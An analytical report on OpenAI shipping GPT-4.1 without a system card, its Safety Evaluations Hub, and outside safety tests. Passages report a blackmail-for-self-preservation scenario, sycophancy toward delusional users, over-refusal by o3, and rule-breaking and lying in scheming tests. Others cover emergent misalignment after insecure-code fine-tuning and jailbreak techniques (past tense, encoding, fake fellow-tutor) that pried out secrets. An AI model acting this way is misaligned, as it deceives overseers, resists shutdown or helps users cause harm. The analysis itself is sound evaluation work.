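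Until then, GPT-4.1's direct customers had been developers, who can run their own tests before adopting a model. Most ChatGPT subscribers won't do that, so they depend more on what OpenAI publishes.

### Why OpenAI opened the hub

In the introduction to its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), OpenAI wrote that system cards describe a model's safety at launch, whereas the hub would let it share results "on an ongoing basis". It hoped this would make the safety of its systems easier to follow over time and support transparency across the field. It also called the page part of an "ongoing company-wide effort to communicate more proactively about safety". OpenAI didn't mention the missing system card for GPT-4.1 in the introduction.

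Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had promised to "communicate more proactively" after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The update, which rolled out in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April, made the model flatter users and also validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that Sunday to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

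OpenAI explained the failure on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, OpenAI rewards a model for answers that do well on several signals, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it had added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

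The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking future launches, and to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models along with their known limitations.

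In the same post, OpenAI wrote that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch", referring to changes to how ChatGPT treats its users. The statement is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without any safety results less than three weeks earlier, although GPT-4.1 was not yet in ChatGPT.

The hub fits OpenAI's general promise to communicate better, but it would not have helped with the failure that led to that promise, which was the sycophancy of the April version of GPT-4o. None of the hub's tests at launch measured sycophancy, so that model could have done well on all of them.

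OpenAI had also just received bad press. Earlier on 14 May, CNBC published *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products* (2025), which drew on interviews with more than a dozen AI professionals. The article mentioned that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It also reported that OpenAI had run its severe-risk tests for o1 on versions earlier than the one it released. Heidecke told CNBC that those versions were nearly final and that the later changes were too minor to require new tests. He acknowledged that OpenAI had missed an opportunity to explain the difference more clearly.

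A second article, CNBC's *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and ‘illicit advice’*, pointed out that the hub appeared hours after the critical story. It added that CNBC had contacted OpenAI well before publishing, so the company knew the story was coming. This might explain why OpenAI released the hub that day, but the launch of GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT explains the timing at least as well. CNBC's questions are less likely to explain why OpenAI built the hub, since collecting and presenting results for many models probably took longer than a few days.

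*Safety evaluations hub* (이, 2025), a set of slides for a seminar at Seoul National University, cited a Korean newspaper report and said the hub was ostensibly for transparency but was really a response to controversy over some of OpenAI's models. The slides also presented the hub as OpenAI's response to the sycophancy episode.

The dispute over GPT-4.1 probably influenced the timing most. OpenAI was about to offer ChatGPT's paying users a model with no published safety results, and the hub gave it a place to publish some without writing a system card. The sycophancy episode better explains how OpenAI described the project. These are inferences from dates and wording, and OpenAI may well have been planning such a page before either problem arose.

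### The four kinds of test

At launch, the hub's tests used only text and covered forbidden content, jailbreaks, invented facts and conflicting instructions.

For the first kind, OpenAI sends a model requests for forbidden content, such as hateful text or advice on breaking the law, along with harmless requests. An autograder then produces two scores. The first, not_unsafe, measures whether the answers are safe and follow OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The second, not_overrefuse, is the share of harmless requests that the model agreed to. It is a check on the first, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect 1.00 on not_unsafe but zero on not_overrefuse.

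OpenAI used the standard and harder sets of requests from its system cards and broke down the results for the more severe categories of content. The *o1 System Card* (2024) includes two more sets that OpenAI did not put on the hub. One contains toxic conversations from a public collection of a million ChatGPT logs, and the other contains innocent questions that sound violent, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

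Most models on the hub scored 0.99 for not_unsafe, according to eWeek's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub* (2025). GPT-4 Turbo and two 2024 versions of GPT-4o scored slightly lower. OpenAI calls this saturation, when models score so close to perfect that a test no longer tells them apart. Scores for not_overrefuse varied more, with o3-mini highest at 0.80 and the other models between 0.65 and 0.79. The harmless requests in this test touch on dangerous subjects, so these scores don't mean that ChatGPT turned down a fifth or more of all harmless requests.

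OpenAI again used human-written prompts and StrongReject to test for jailbreaks. Its StrongReject measure, goodness@0.1, counts only the most effective tenth of techniques for each prompt.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this measure can differ from an ordinary refusal score. Suppose a tester has three forbidden questions and 20 jailbreak techniques, and grades every answer from 0 (fully harmful) to 1 (safe). The model refuses all three questions when the tester asks them plainly. For each question, it gives safe answers against 18 of the 20 techniques, and the other two, which can vary by question, work to some extent.

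| Invented question | Asked plainly | Average over all 20 techniques | Grades for the two best techniques | goodness@0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.0 and 0.2 | 0.10 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.30 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Average | 1.00 | 0.93 | | 0.30 |

To get goodness@0.1, the tester takes the most effective tenth of the techniques for each question (two out of 20), averages the model's grades against them, and then averages the results over the questions. The same imaginary model scores 1.00 on plain requests, 0.93 against a typical jailbreak and 0.30 on goodness@0.1.

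A goodness@0.1 score of 0.23 therefore means that the model does badly against the jailbreak techniques that work best on it, not that 77% of jailbreaks succeed. This is a sensible thing to measure because an attacker can keep trying techniques until one works, or look up ones that have worked for other people.

On the hub's two jailbreak tests, models scored 0.90 to 1.00 on the human-written prompts but only 0.23 to 0.85 on StrongReject. eWeek concluded that the models were generally robust against manual attacks but susceptible to automated ones. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring, because OpenAI counts only the most effective techniques in StrongReject and appears to count every prompt in the human-written set.

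OpenAI tested for hallucinations, or invented facts, with SimpleQA, a set of 4,000 factual questions with short answers, and PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on public facts. The models had to answer without browsing the web, though OpenAI expected that browsing would improve some of the results. It reported accuracy, meaning how often the model was right, and a hallucination rate.

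OpenAI describes accuracy as covering "attempted answers", which is a little confusing. If accuracy and hallucination rate both covered only the questions a model tried to answer, they should add up to 1. In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI gave GPT-4o an accuracy of 0.28 on PersonQA and a hallucination rate of 0.52, which add up to 0.80. Most likely both are shares of all the questions, and GPT-4o declined to answer the remaining fifth.

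If so, accuracy is a poor guide to how often a model makes things up. GPT-4.5 was right much more often than o1 on PersonQA (0.78 compared with 0.55), but their hallucination rates were almost the same (0.19 and 0.20) because o1 more often gave no answer. A customer choosing a model to answer questions about people might reasonably prefer one that more often gives no answer.

OpenAI had also given the hallucination tests less weight than the refusal tests in its release decisions. On 2 May, it wrote that it had used the hallucination tests more to track overall progress than to block launches. It promised to change this as part of its response to the sycophancy problem.

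Finally, the instruction hierarchy tests measure whether a model follows the higher-priority instruction when instructions conflict. OpenAI trains its models to put system messages first, then messages from the product's developer, then messages from the user. For example, a shop might tell its chat assistant never to offer discounts, and a customer might then claim to be the manager and order it to offer one. The model passes if it follows the shop's instruction.

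Models differed more in how they handled conflicting instructions than in refusals. They followed the system message over the user's in 50% to 85% of conflicts, the system message over the developer's in 55% to 93%, and the developer's message over the user's in 15% to 77%. These results matter for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI sold it to developers partly on its ability to follow instructions.

The GPT-4.5 card included a more realistic version of the test. OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor and not to reveal the answer, and then had a user try to trick it. GPT-4o withheld the answer 33% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4.5 and 95% for o1. According to the online tutorial *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, a later version of the hub included the tutor test, along with tests of whether a model can keep a password secret.

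### GPT-4.1's scores and the comparison with GPT-4o

eWeek reported five of GPT-4.1's scores the day after the hub opened. They appear below with the range for all models on the hub, and with the scores that OpenAI had given GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in February.

| Test (higher is better) | GPT-4.1, hub | All models, hub | GPT-4o, February | GPT-4.5, February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard refusals, not_unsafe | 0.99 | mostly 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
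| Human-written jailbreaks | 0.96 | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| StrongReject, goodness@0.1 | 0.23 | 0.23 to 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| SimpleQA accuracy | 0.40 | 0.09 to 0.59 | not in the card | not in the card |
| PersonQA accuracy | 0.63 | 0.17 to 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

GPT-4.1 scored close to the best model on the hub on PersonQA, and fairly well on SimpleQA. If both scores are shares of all questions, its accuracy means it could have invented answers to at most 37% of the PersonQA questions and 60% of the SimpleQA ones. The 60% limit is not very reassuring for a model answering from memory.

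GPT-4.1 had the lowest StrongReject score of any model on the hub. OpenAI describes the test as using "common attacks from the literature", which anyone can look up and copy. eWeek described them as advanced, research-level attacks, which makes a low score sound less serious than it is.

James White of the security company CalypsoAI said in a CNBC article that day that newer models were easier to trick into doing bad things. GPT-4.1's result fits that claim, but the hub's results as a whole don't. o3, which came out two days after GPT-4.1, scored higher, and o1 had scored 0.87 on the same measure in February. OpenAI's reasoning models seem to have been much harder to jailbreak with known techniques than non-reasoning models such as GPT-4.1.

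Heidecke claimed that GPT-4.1 performed at parity with GPT-4o, and on standard refusals and human-written jailbreaks the two models are within 0.01 of each other. But parity on standard refusals means little, because most of OpenAI's models score 0.99 on that test and GPT-4.1 was at parity with o3 on it too. On PersonQA, GPT-4.1 was right more than twice as often as GPT-4o had been in February, so the claim understates its performance there.

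The StrongReject result weakens Heidecke's claim because GPT-4.1 scored 0.23, well below GPT-4o's 0.37. When OpenAI described GPT-4.5 in February as performing "close to GPT-4o" on jailbreaks, the gap on this test was 0.03, compared with 0.14 for GPT-4.1.

That gap calls for caution because the February scores are for whichever version of GPT-4o was current then, and OpenAI updated the model five times in its first year. In its April card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI warned that its scores for models already in service came from their latest versions and might differ from those published at launch. GPT-4o's not_overrefuse score on the standard set fell from 0.90 in OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* to 0.71 in the later GPT-4.5 card, so either the test or the model had changed in between.

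The range on the hub avoids this difficulty because OpenAI presented those scores together. The hub listed at least two versions of GPT-4o, and no model on the page scored below 0.23 on StrongReject, so GPT-4.1 could have tied with a version of GPT-4o but could not have beaten one. Heidecke's claim is fair for most of the tests in the table but doubtful for StrongReject, the jailbreak test on which the models' scores differed most.

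He might also have compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.5, which it was replacing in the API. Based on the February figures, developers who switched got a much cheaper model that scored the same on standard refusals and lower on both jailbreak tests and PersonQA.

GPT-4o's 0.37 was already low, so GPT-4.1's 0.23 probably didn't make much difference to someone determined to get forbidden text out of an OpenAI model. A developer building a public chatbot had more reason to care, because the score suggests that GPT-4.1's own training would not be enough to stop a persistent user and that the product would need other filters.

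### What a system card would have added

The GPT-4.5 card from February is a good comparison, since OpenAI said that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model either.

| Item | GPT-4.5's system card | The hub at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Training and data | General description | None |
| Refusals, text only | Four sets of requests | Two of the four |
| Refusals, text with images | One set | None |
| Jailbreaks | StrongReject and human-written prompts | The same |
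| Invented facts | PersonQA | PersonQA and SimpleQA |
| Social bias | One test | None |
| Conflicting instructions | System against user, with tutor, phrase and password tests | Conflicts among system, developer and user messages |
| Red teaming | Two sets of hard prompts from earlier rounds | Only the human-written jailbreaks |
| Severe risks | Test results and a rating for each category | None |
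| Outside assessment | Apollo Research and METR | None |
| Comparison with other models | Mainly GPT-4o and o1 | All models on the page |
| Updates | Describes the model at launch | Periodic |

The hub was better than the card in a few respects. It had a second test of invented facts, it covered developer messages, and it let readers compare many models without searching through separate PDFs. OpenAI also gave version dates for at least some models there, which it has not always done in system cards. *Silent Updates* (2026), a paper on what AI companies disclose after a release, found that OpenAI's forty-page card for GPT-5 does not specify which dated version the company tested, so an outsider using the API can't tell which version the published scores belong to.

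The hub's biggest omission was severe risk. Readers could not tell from it whether OpenAI had tested GPT-4.1 for help with weapons or hacking, and quite possibly OpenAI had not. In its 2 May post, OpenAI said it ran severe-risk checks on "potentially frontier models". It reserved red teaming for frontier models and for those "introducing risky new product surfaces". OpenAI maintained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and offered no new ways of interacting, so its process may not have required either severe-risk checks or red teaming.

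Readers of the hub could not tell whether OpenAI had skipped a test or had run it without publishing the results. A system card would probably have made this clear. When OpenAI skipped a new round of human red teaming for GPT-4.5, it said so in that model's system card and explained why.

The harder red-teaming prompts would also have been a better check on Heidecke's claim than the standard refusals. In February, GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to 50% of one set and 40% of the other, so another model could have scored well above or below it.

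The lack of image tests matters because GPT-4.1 accepts images, and models can behave quite differently with them. In February, GPT-4o agreed to 71% of the harmless requests in the standard text set, but only 48% of those that combined text and images. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 71% and 31%. A developer who relied on GPT-4.1's text scores could easily misjudge a product that reads photographs or scanned documents.

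OpenAI described each test on the hub in a few sentences. Its system cards usually describe the same tests at only slightly greater length, but they also include worked examples and a short discussion of the results. Outsiders could repeat StrongReject and SimpleQA on GPT-4.1, but not the refusal tests or PersonQA, which, as 이 pointed out, were not public. According to the same slides, the hub was for sharing results, and the tests would become public gradually.

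OpenAI wrote that the hub showed "a subset" of its safety evaluations and was "only intended to provide a snapshot". For a more complete view, it advised readers to consider the scores alongside its system cards, its Preparedness Framework assessments and the research it publishes with individual launches. Readers could follow that advice for o3 or GPT-4.5, but GPT-4.1 had no system card.

Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* objected that OpenAI runs the tests and chooses which results to share, so nobody can be sure that it will disclose every problem. GPT-4.1's StrongReject score is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't publish only flattering results, because it made a new model look the worst, or tied for the worst, of all the models on the page. But OpenAI can also be selective about which tests it includes, and it left out sycophancy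 less than three weeks after withdrawing a model for it.

The objection also applies to system cards, since OpenAI writes them and runs most of the tests in them. But the GPT-4.5 card included some outside findings, while the hub had none on GPT-4.1 or any other model.

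## What outside tests of GPT-4.1 found, April to August 2025

People outside OpenAI began publishing tests of GPT-4.1 eight days after its release, about three weeks before OpenAI put its own scores on the hub. Their results help show whether a system card would have told users anything important.

### A chatbot moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1

SplxAI, the security company whose data scientist Dominik Jurinčić had questioned the missing card, made an early comparison with GPT-4o. In *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025), dated 22 April, the company explained that it expected many businesses to switch models without checking the new one's safety. It also had a commercial motive, since it sells this kind of testing.

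SplxAI created a chatbot that played a fictional financial adviser for wealthy clients. It used the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, to tell the chatbot to stick to finance, avoid mentioning competitors and keep an admin login and a payment token secret. It then tried more than 1,000 attacks on both models, in 11 categories that included phishing, profanity and data theft.

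In the first round, SplxAI gave both models the same prompt, which it had designed for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 failed more than twice as often according to the report's summary, and three times as often according to its main text. For the second round, SplxAI edited the prompt to follow OpenAI's advice for GPT-4.1, which failed three times as often as GPT-4o. The gap was clearest in requests unrelated to the chatbot's job, of which GPT-4o carried out about 9% and GPT-4.1 nearly 30%. Finally, SplxAI wrote a new prompt for GPT-4.1 alone, and the model rejected most of the attacks.

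SplxAI called some of these failures "intentional misuse", but its examples are milder than the term suggests. They include writing content, coding, answering trivia questions and converting units. A bank would not want strangers using its chatbot as a free coding assistant, but that is far less serious than helping someone build a weapon.

SplxAI's explanation was that GPT-4.1 follows explicit instructions closely, while GPT-4o more readily infers what a developer would not want. This is plausible, and OpenAI's prompting guide describes GPT-4.1 in similar terms. But the original prompt already told the model to decline off-topic requests and gave a question about Formula 1 as an example, so GPT-4.1 was also failing to follow a fairly explicit instruction. The second round is harder to interpret because SplxAI not only reworded the prompt but also removed a rule about treating suspicious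 input critically and a section on specific threats. These deletions may have made GPT-4.1 do worse, but they don't make the comparison unfair, since GPT-4o had the same edited prompt.

The test covered a single imaginary chatbot, and nobody else could repeat it exactly because SplxAI kept its full list of attacks private. It was still useful to businesses about to switch to GPT-4.1, because it suggested that an old prompt might stop working well and that a thorough rewrite could fix most of the problem. OpenAI did not mention this in its launch post but did in the later guide.

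Two other security companies published assessments, but these are less helpful here because a score on a vendor's own scale doesn't show whether a developer would have been better off staying with GPT-4o. Protect AI's *GPT-4.1 Assessment* used the company's own scanning product and gave the highest risk score to GPT-4.1 mini, which free ChatGPT users would soon get. Lakera's *GPT-4.1 Risk Report*, dated 22 May 2025, gave GPT-4.1 a risk score of 71.62 and ranked it fifth overall.

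### Fine-tuning on insecure code

OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-4.1 through its API, and researchers found a larger difference between the two models after fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after someone fine-tunes a model on a narrow task, such as writing code with hidden security flaws. The fine-tuned model may answer an innocent question unrelated to code by saying that AI should enslave humans, or by suggesting hiring a hitman to deal with an annoying husband.

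Owain Evans, of the Berkeley research group Truthful AI, and his colleagues first described the effect in February 2025, using GPT-4o. On 23 April, in a talk to other researchers titled *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) reported that GPT-4.1 had "substantially higher probabilities of misaligned responses".

The full results appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned the models on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. They counted scores below 30 as misaligned and discarded incoherent answers, according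 to the paper's supplement.

GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers before this training and gave them about 20% of the time afterwards. After training, GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers think the effect generally grows with a model's size and ability.

The researchers ran several controls to find the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same flawed code in examples where the user had asked for the flaws, such as for a security lesson. They therefore suspect that the effect comes more from the assistant's apparent intent in the training examples than from the flawed code.

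Others have since repeated the comparison. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, used the same training data and questions, and reported the average alignment score for each model:

| Average alignment score (higher is better) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| After fine-tuning on secure code | 95.7 | 93.6 |
| After fine-tuning on insecure code | 67.7 | 41.9 |

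GPT-4.1 also had a lower final score than the two Qwen models in the same study. Costa and Vicente confirmed that the result is repeatable, but they too used GPT-4o as the judge, so their scores share any bias in its grading.

The first row of the table matters most for the dispute over the system card because it shows that the two models were practically identical on these questions before fine-tuning. The same test on GPT-4.1 as OpenAI shipped it would therefore have shown nothing unusual. Refusal tests might have missed the problem even after fine-tuning, since the models trained on insecure code still mostly refused harmful requests, according to Evans.

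It is less clear how often this would happen to a real customer. Few companies would train a model entirely on sabotaged code, and Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not predict how much harm a model can do in practice. They also cite OpenAI researchers who found that the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure.

That threshold may be too reassuring. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models trained on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. The models, including GPT-4.1, looked aligned in standard tests but misbehaved when a system prompt placed them in a coding setting, and did so more often as the share of insecure code in training rose. A company could therefore fine-tune GPT-4.1 on a poor dataset, find nothing wrong when checking it with ordinary questions, and then use it for coding, which is what OpenAI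 mainly sold it for.

### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

On 27 August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's public models. They had run the tests that summer and relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the models so that these would not interfere.

Anthropic tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. According to an unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Claude-based agents produced thousands of conversations with simulated users. Another agent ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long. Anthropic's researchers also wrote fictional scenarios by hand in which a model could blackmail someone or leak documents.

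GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users do harm. They gave detailed help with making drugs, developing bioweapons and planning terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* quoted Anthropic's description of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as "more permissive than we would expect". o3 was the least likely to help, but it was also overly cautious and wrongly refused about 4% of requests in one set of extreme cases.

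GPT-4.1 also did badly on sycophancy. All the models sometimes agreed with simulated users who had delusional beliefs, including paranoid ones. This happened most often with GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4, which would object at first and then give in as the conversation went on. Every model, including GPT-4.1, would attempt blackmail to stay in operation if the scenario gave it a strong enough motive and a clear opportunity.

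Anthropic was not acutely worried that any of the models would carry out serious sabotage or escape human control. It was "somewhat concerned" about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3.

These results are not a reliable measure of real-world harm. The scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the conversations, which could have favoured Claude. Most of its tests also used a format that doesn't suit OpenAI's API, though Anthropic thought this mainly disadvantaged reasoning models, which GPT-4.1 is not. The relaxed safeguards are the most important limit on the misuse results. In a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Anthropic said many of the harmful uses it had studied might be impossible in practice if safeguards outside the model blocked them.

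### OpenAI's results for GPT-4.1

OpenAI (2025) used its half of the exercise mainly to test Claude, but included GPT-4.1 and its other models for comparison. It warned that the tests were deliberately difficult and that it had designed some of them around weaknesses in its own models.

To test jailbreaks, OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions from StrongReject, with about 20 variations of each. The two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, did clearly worse than the rest. OpenAI had already published GPT-4.1's low score on the hub, but now it also explained which techniques worked on the model. One was to put the question in the past tense, for example by asking how restaurant owners used to fake hygiene records before an inspection. Light disguises, such as encoding the text, also worked. OpenAI checked many of the grades by hand and found that the autograder had made a lot of mistakes,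 but still considered the weakness of these two models "extremely clear".

GPT-4.1 was also weaker than o3 and o4-mini at keeping to its role as a maths tutor when users tried to get the answer out of it. Far-fetched claims, such as that the tutor had become a secret superhero, worked on none of the seven models OpenAI tested, but a calm message from a supposed fellow tutor who wanted to evaluate the teaching worked on all but one. When OpenAI also put the tutoring rules in a developer message, GPT-4.1's score rose above 0.75.

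GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o outperformed o3 and o4-mini on a test of facts about people, and GPT-4o did best. The test counted an entire answer as a hallucination if any detail was wrong. On SimpleQA, OpenAI found that its models almost always attempted an answer when they couldn't browse the web, so GPT-4.1's error rate on the hub's version was probably close to the 60% maximum implied by its accuracy score.

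The last set of tests measured scheming. OpenAI put each model through 13 simulated tasks 100 times and counted how often it broke a rule or lied about what it had done. OpenAI's reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates, with GPT-4.1 in between. OpenAI cautioned against drawing broad conclusions from so few invented situations.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* concluded that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks while general chat models like GPT-4.1 were open to misuse. This is right about GPT-4.1, but the contrast is too simple. o4-mini, a reasoning model, did well on OpenAI's jailbreak tests but was among the models that cooperated most with simulated criminals in Anthropic's tests. Resisting clever prompts and refusing harmful requests that are stated plainly seem to be partly separate.

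### What a system card would have included

A card for GPT-4.1 on the model of OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* would have covered some of these findings:

| Finding about GPT-4.1 | Would an ordinary card have covered it? |
|---|---|
| Weak against known jailbreaks | Yes, with StrongReject |
| Often wrong when answering from memory | Yes, at least for questions about people |
| Gives in to users who argue with its instructions | Yes, with the tutor test |
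| Does off-topic work when given a prompt written for GPT-4o | Not directly |
| Helps with harmful plans in simulated conversations | Probably not in this form |
| Comes to agree with delusional users | No, OpenAI had no sycophancy test before launch |
| Becomes misaligned after training on insecure code | No, this was still new research |

OpenAI published jailbreak and factual scores on the hub in May, so the missing card mostly delayed those results by a month. The tutor test is a better argument for a card, because a low score in April would have warned developers that users could talk GPT-4.1 out of its instructions. This is close to what SplxAI found with its chatbot.

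Anthropic's results on harmful requests and GPT-4.1's score of 0.99 on OpenAI's standard refusal test can both be accurate despite the apparent conflict. Anthropic used long conversations and sometimes gave the models permissive system prompts, while a standard test mostly checks the reply to a prepared request. An ordinary system card might have included some sign of the problem in its results for the harder red-teaming prompts, but it would not have shown a model helping to plan a terrorist attack over many turns.

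Emergent misalignment is a slightly different case, because the test existed when GPT-4.1 came out. Evans and his colleagues had published their questions and training data about two months earlier, and OpenAI could have run them. But nobody yet treated this as a standard safety check. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study of the effect by OpenAI's own researchers, including Johannes Heidecke, came out in June. It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for leaving such a new test out of a card in April, but more reasonable to ask why it didn't tell the customers fine-tuning GPT-4.1 about the model's stronger reaction once that result was public.

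### Whether GPT-4.1 posed a new risk

None of these tests shows that GPT-4.1 could give someone a new way to cause mass harm. Anthropic's bioweapons result comes closest, but it concerns the model's willingness to help and provides little evidence of whether the help was useful. OpenAI's severe-risk results for o3 are still a better guide to how useful such help could be.

Still, the comparison with o3 is less informative about everyday misuse than OpenAI suggested. o3 was more capable, but it also refused more often. For someone who wants instructions for making an illegal drug, a weaker model that answers is more useful than a stronger one that refuses. By that standard, GPT-4.1 could be the riskier of the two even though it was less capable.

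The comparison with GPT-4o is more favorable to OpenAI. Anthropic put both models in the same permissive group, and OpenAI found both easy to jailbreak. Anyone who could get harmful help from GPT-4.1 could probably have got it from GPT-4o, which supports Zvi Mowshowitz's view that the new model added very little risk of this kind.

However, GPT-4.1 strayed off topic more often than GPT-4o when developers reused an old prompt, and it became misaligned more than twice as often after fine-tuning on insecure code. Heidecke was therefore right that GPT-4.1 raised different safety questions than a frontier model would, but both results count against his claim that it performed at parity with GPT-4o.

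## How often the Safety Evaluations Hub was updated

Researchers were still publishing results about GPT-4.1 in 2026. OpenAI's own routine scores for the model were on the hub, and how well the hub could substitute for a system card depended partly on whether OpenAI kept it current. Limited evidence points to at least one revision after launch. By March 2026, OpenAI had a different website for its safety documents.

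### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI wrote on the hub that it would "update the hub periodically" but did not say how often. One update a year would arguably satisfy that promise.

Press reports from the launch were more specific. Digital Watch's *OpenAI launches AI safety hub* reported that updates would follow major model changes. The Asia Business Daily's *Irrelevant Answers... OpenAI to Continuously Disclose AI Model Safety Assessments* quoted the company as promising an update "whenever there are significant developments", though the English wording may be a translation of a translation.

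The version in the press is easier to check because GPT-5 was clearly a major release, even if the status of other releases is debatable. It became the default model for all logged-in ChatGPT users in August 2025.

"Update" could mean adding a new model, replacing a test, or retesting an existing model after OpenAI had changed it. The last matters most for OpenAI's stated purpose for the hub, tracking safety after launch. An early case came within weeks, on 6 June 2025, when OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it. The new version was meant to improve the length of answers, but OpenAI's automated monitors had detected an increase in content flags. Comparing that version's scores with the previous version's would have been a good use of the hub, but OpenAI's notice gave no scores and didn't mention the hub.

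### The dated evidence

The best record of the hub comes from its first week, when several outlets described the four kinds of test and eWeek listed the range of scores on each. After that, the record has long gaps.

An unofficial copy of the hub has the line "Last updated: May 14, 2025". Investing.com's *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* (2025) called the first group of tests "harmful content" evaluations, while the copy has almost the same description under the heading "Disallowed content". OpenAI may have renamed the group after launch without changing the date, which would make the date a poor guide to edits. But "disallowed content" was already OpenAI's usual term in system cards, and the copy may not be exact, so the difference is weak evidence of a later edit. It also concerns only a heading, not the scores.

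In October 2025, five months after launch, OpenAI still presented the hub as part of its safety work. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), a short brochure, lists the hub under "Transparency", separately from system cards, and links to it. The brochure doesn't show whether the hub's scores had changed since launch.

The best evidence of a revision is the undated tutorial *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, which was online by 10 February 2026. It describes a test set called Production Benchmarks, which none of the launch reports mention. OpenAI introduced that set as new in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, dated 17 July 2025. The hub therefore almost certainly changed at least once between mid-July 2025 and early February 2026, and it may have changed several times.

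The tutorial also lists a variant of the SimpleQA factual test labelled "simpleqa-verified" and gives its size as 4,000 questions, the size of OpenAI's original. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes the variant as 1,000 questions that Google created by building on OpenAI's work. Perhaps OpenAI switched to the smaller set and left the old description, or perhaps the tutorial's author supplied the wrong number. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, labels its results simply "SimpleQA", which is weak evidence that the hub switched later.

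| Date | Evidence | "Last updated" line | Models named | Tests described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–19 May 2025 | Launch reports, including eWeek | Not reported | GPT-4.1, o3-mini, GPT-4 Turbo and two versions of GPT-4o, among others | The original four kinds |
| Unknown | Unofficial copy | 14 May 2025 | None in the text | The original four kinds |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's brochure | Not reported | None | None, only a link |
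| By 10 February 2026 | Tutorial | Not reported | None | The same four kinds, with Production Benchmarks and "simpleqa-verified" |

The table doesn't show which models OpenAI added. OpenAI could have added a new test set along with scores for GPT-5 and every later model, or it could have run the tests only on models already on the hub. The tutorial describes the tests but doesn't name any models.

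### The delay for each new model

Only one delay is certain. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 and published its scores on the hub 30 days later.

For later models, the evidence gives only a conditional upper limit on the delay. If the version of the hub in the tutorial covered every model released by then, the delay for each model was at most the time from its release to 10 February 2026. If that version didn't cover a model, there is no upper limit, and OpenAI may never have added it.

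| Release | Date | Longest delay, if the tutorial's version covered it |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 8 months |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Almost 7 months |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | 5 August 2025 | Just over 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 6 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | About 3 months |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 2 months |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 5 days |
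| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | No limit, since it came out after the tutorial |

These limits are too loose to show whether OpenAI kept its promise. They are consistent with OpenAI having updated the hub on the day of every release, or only once, in January 2026.

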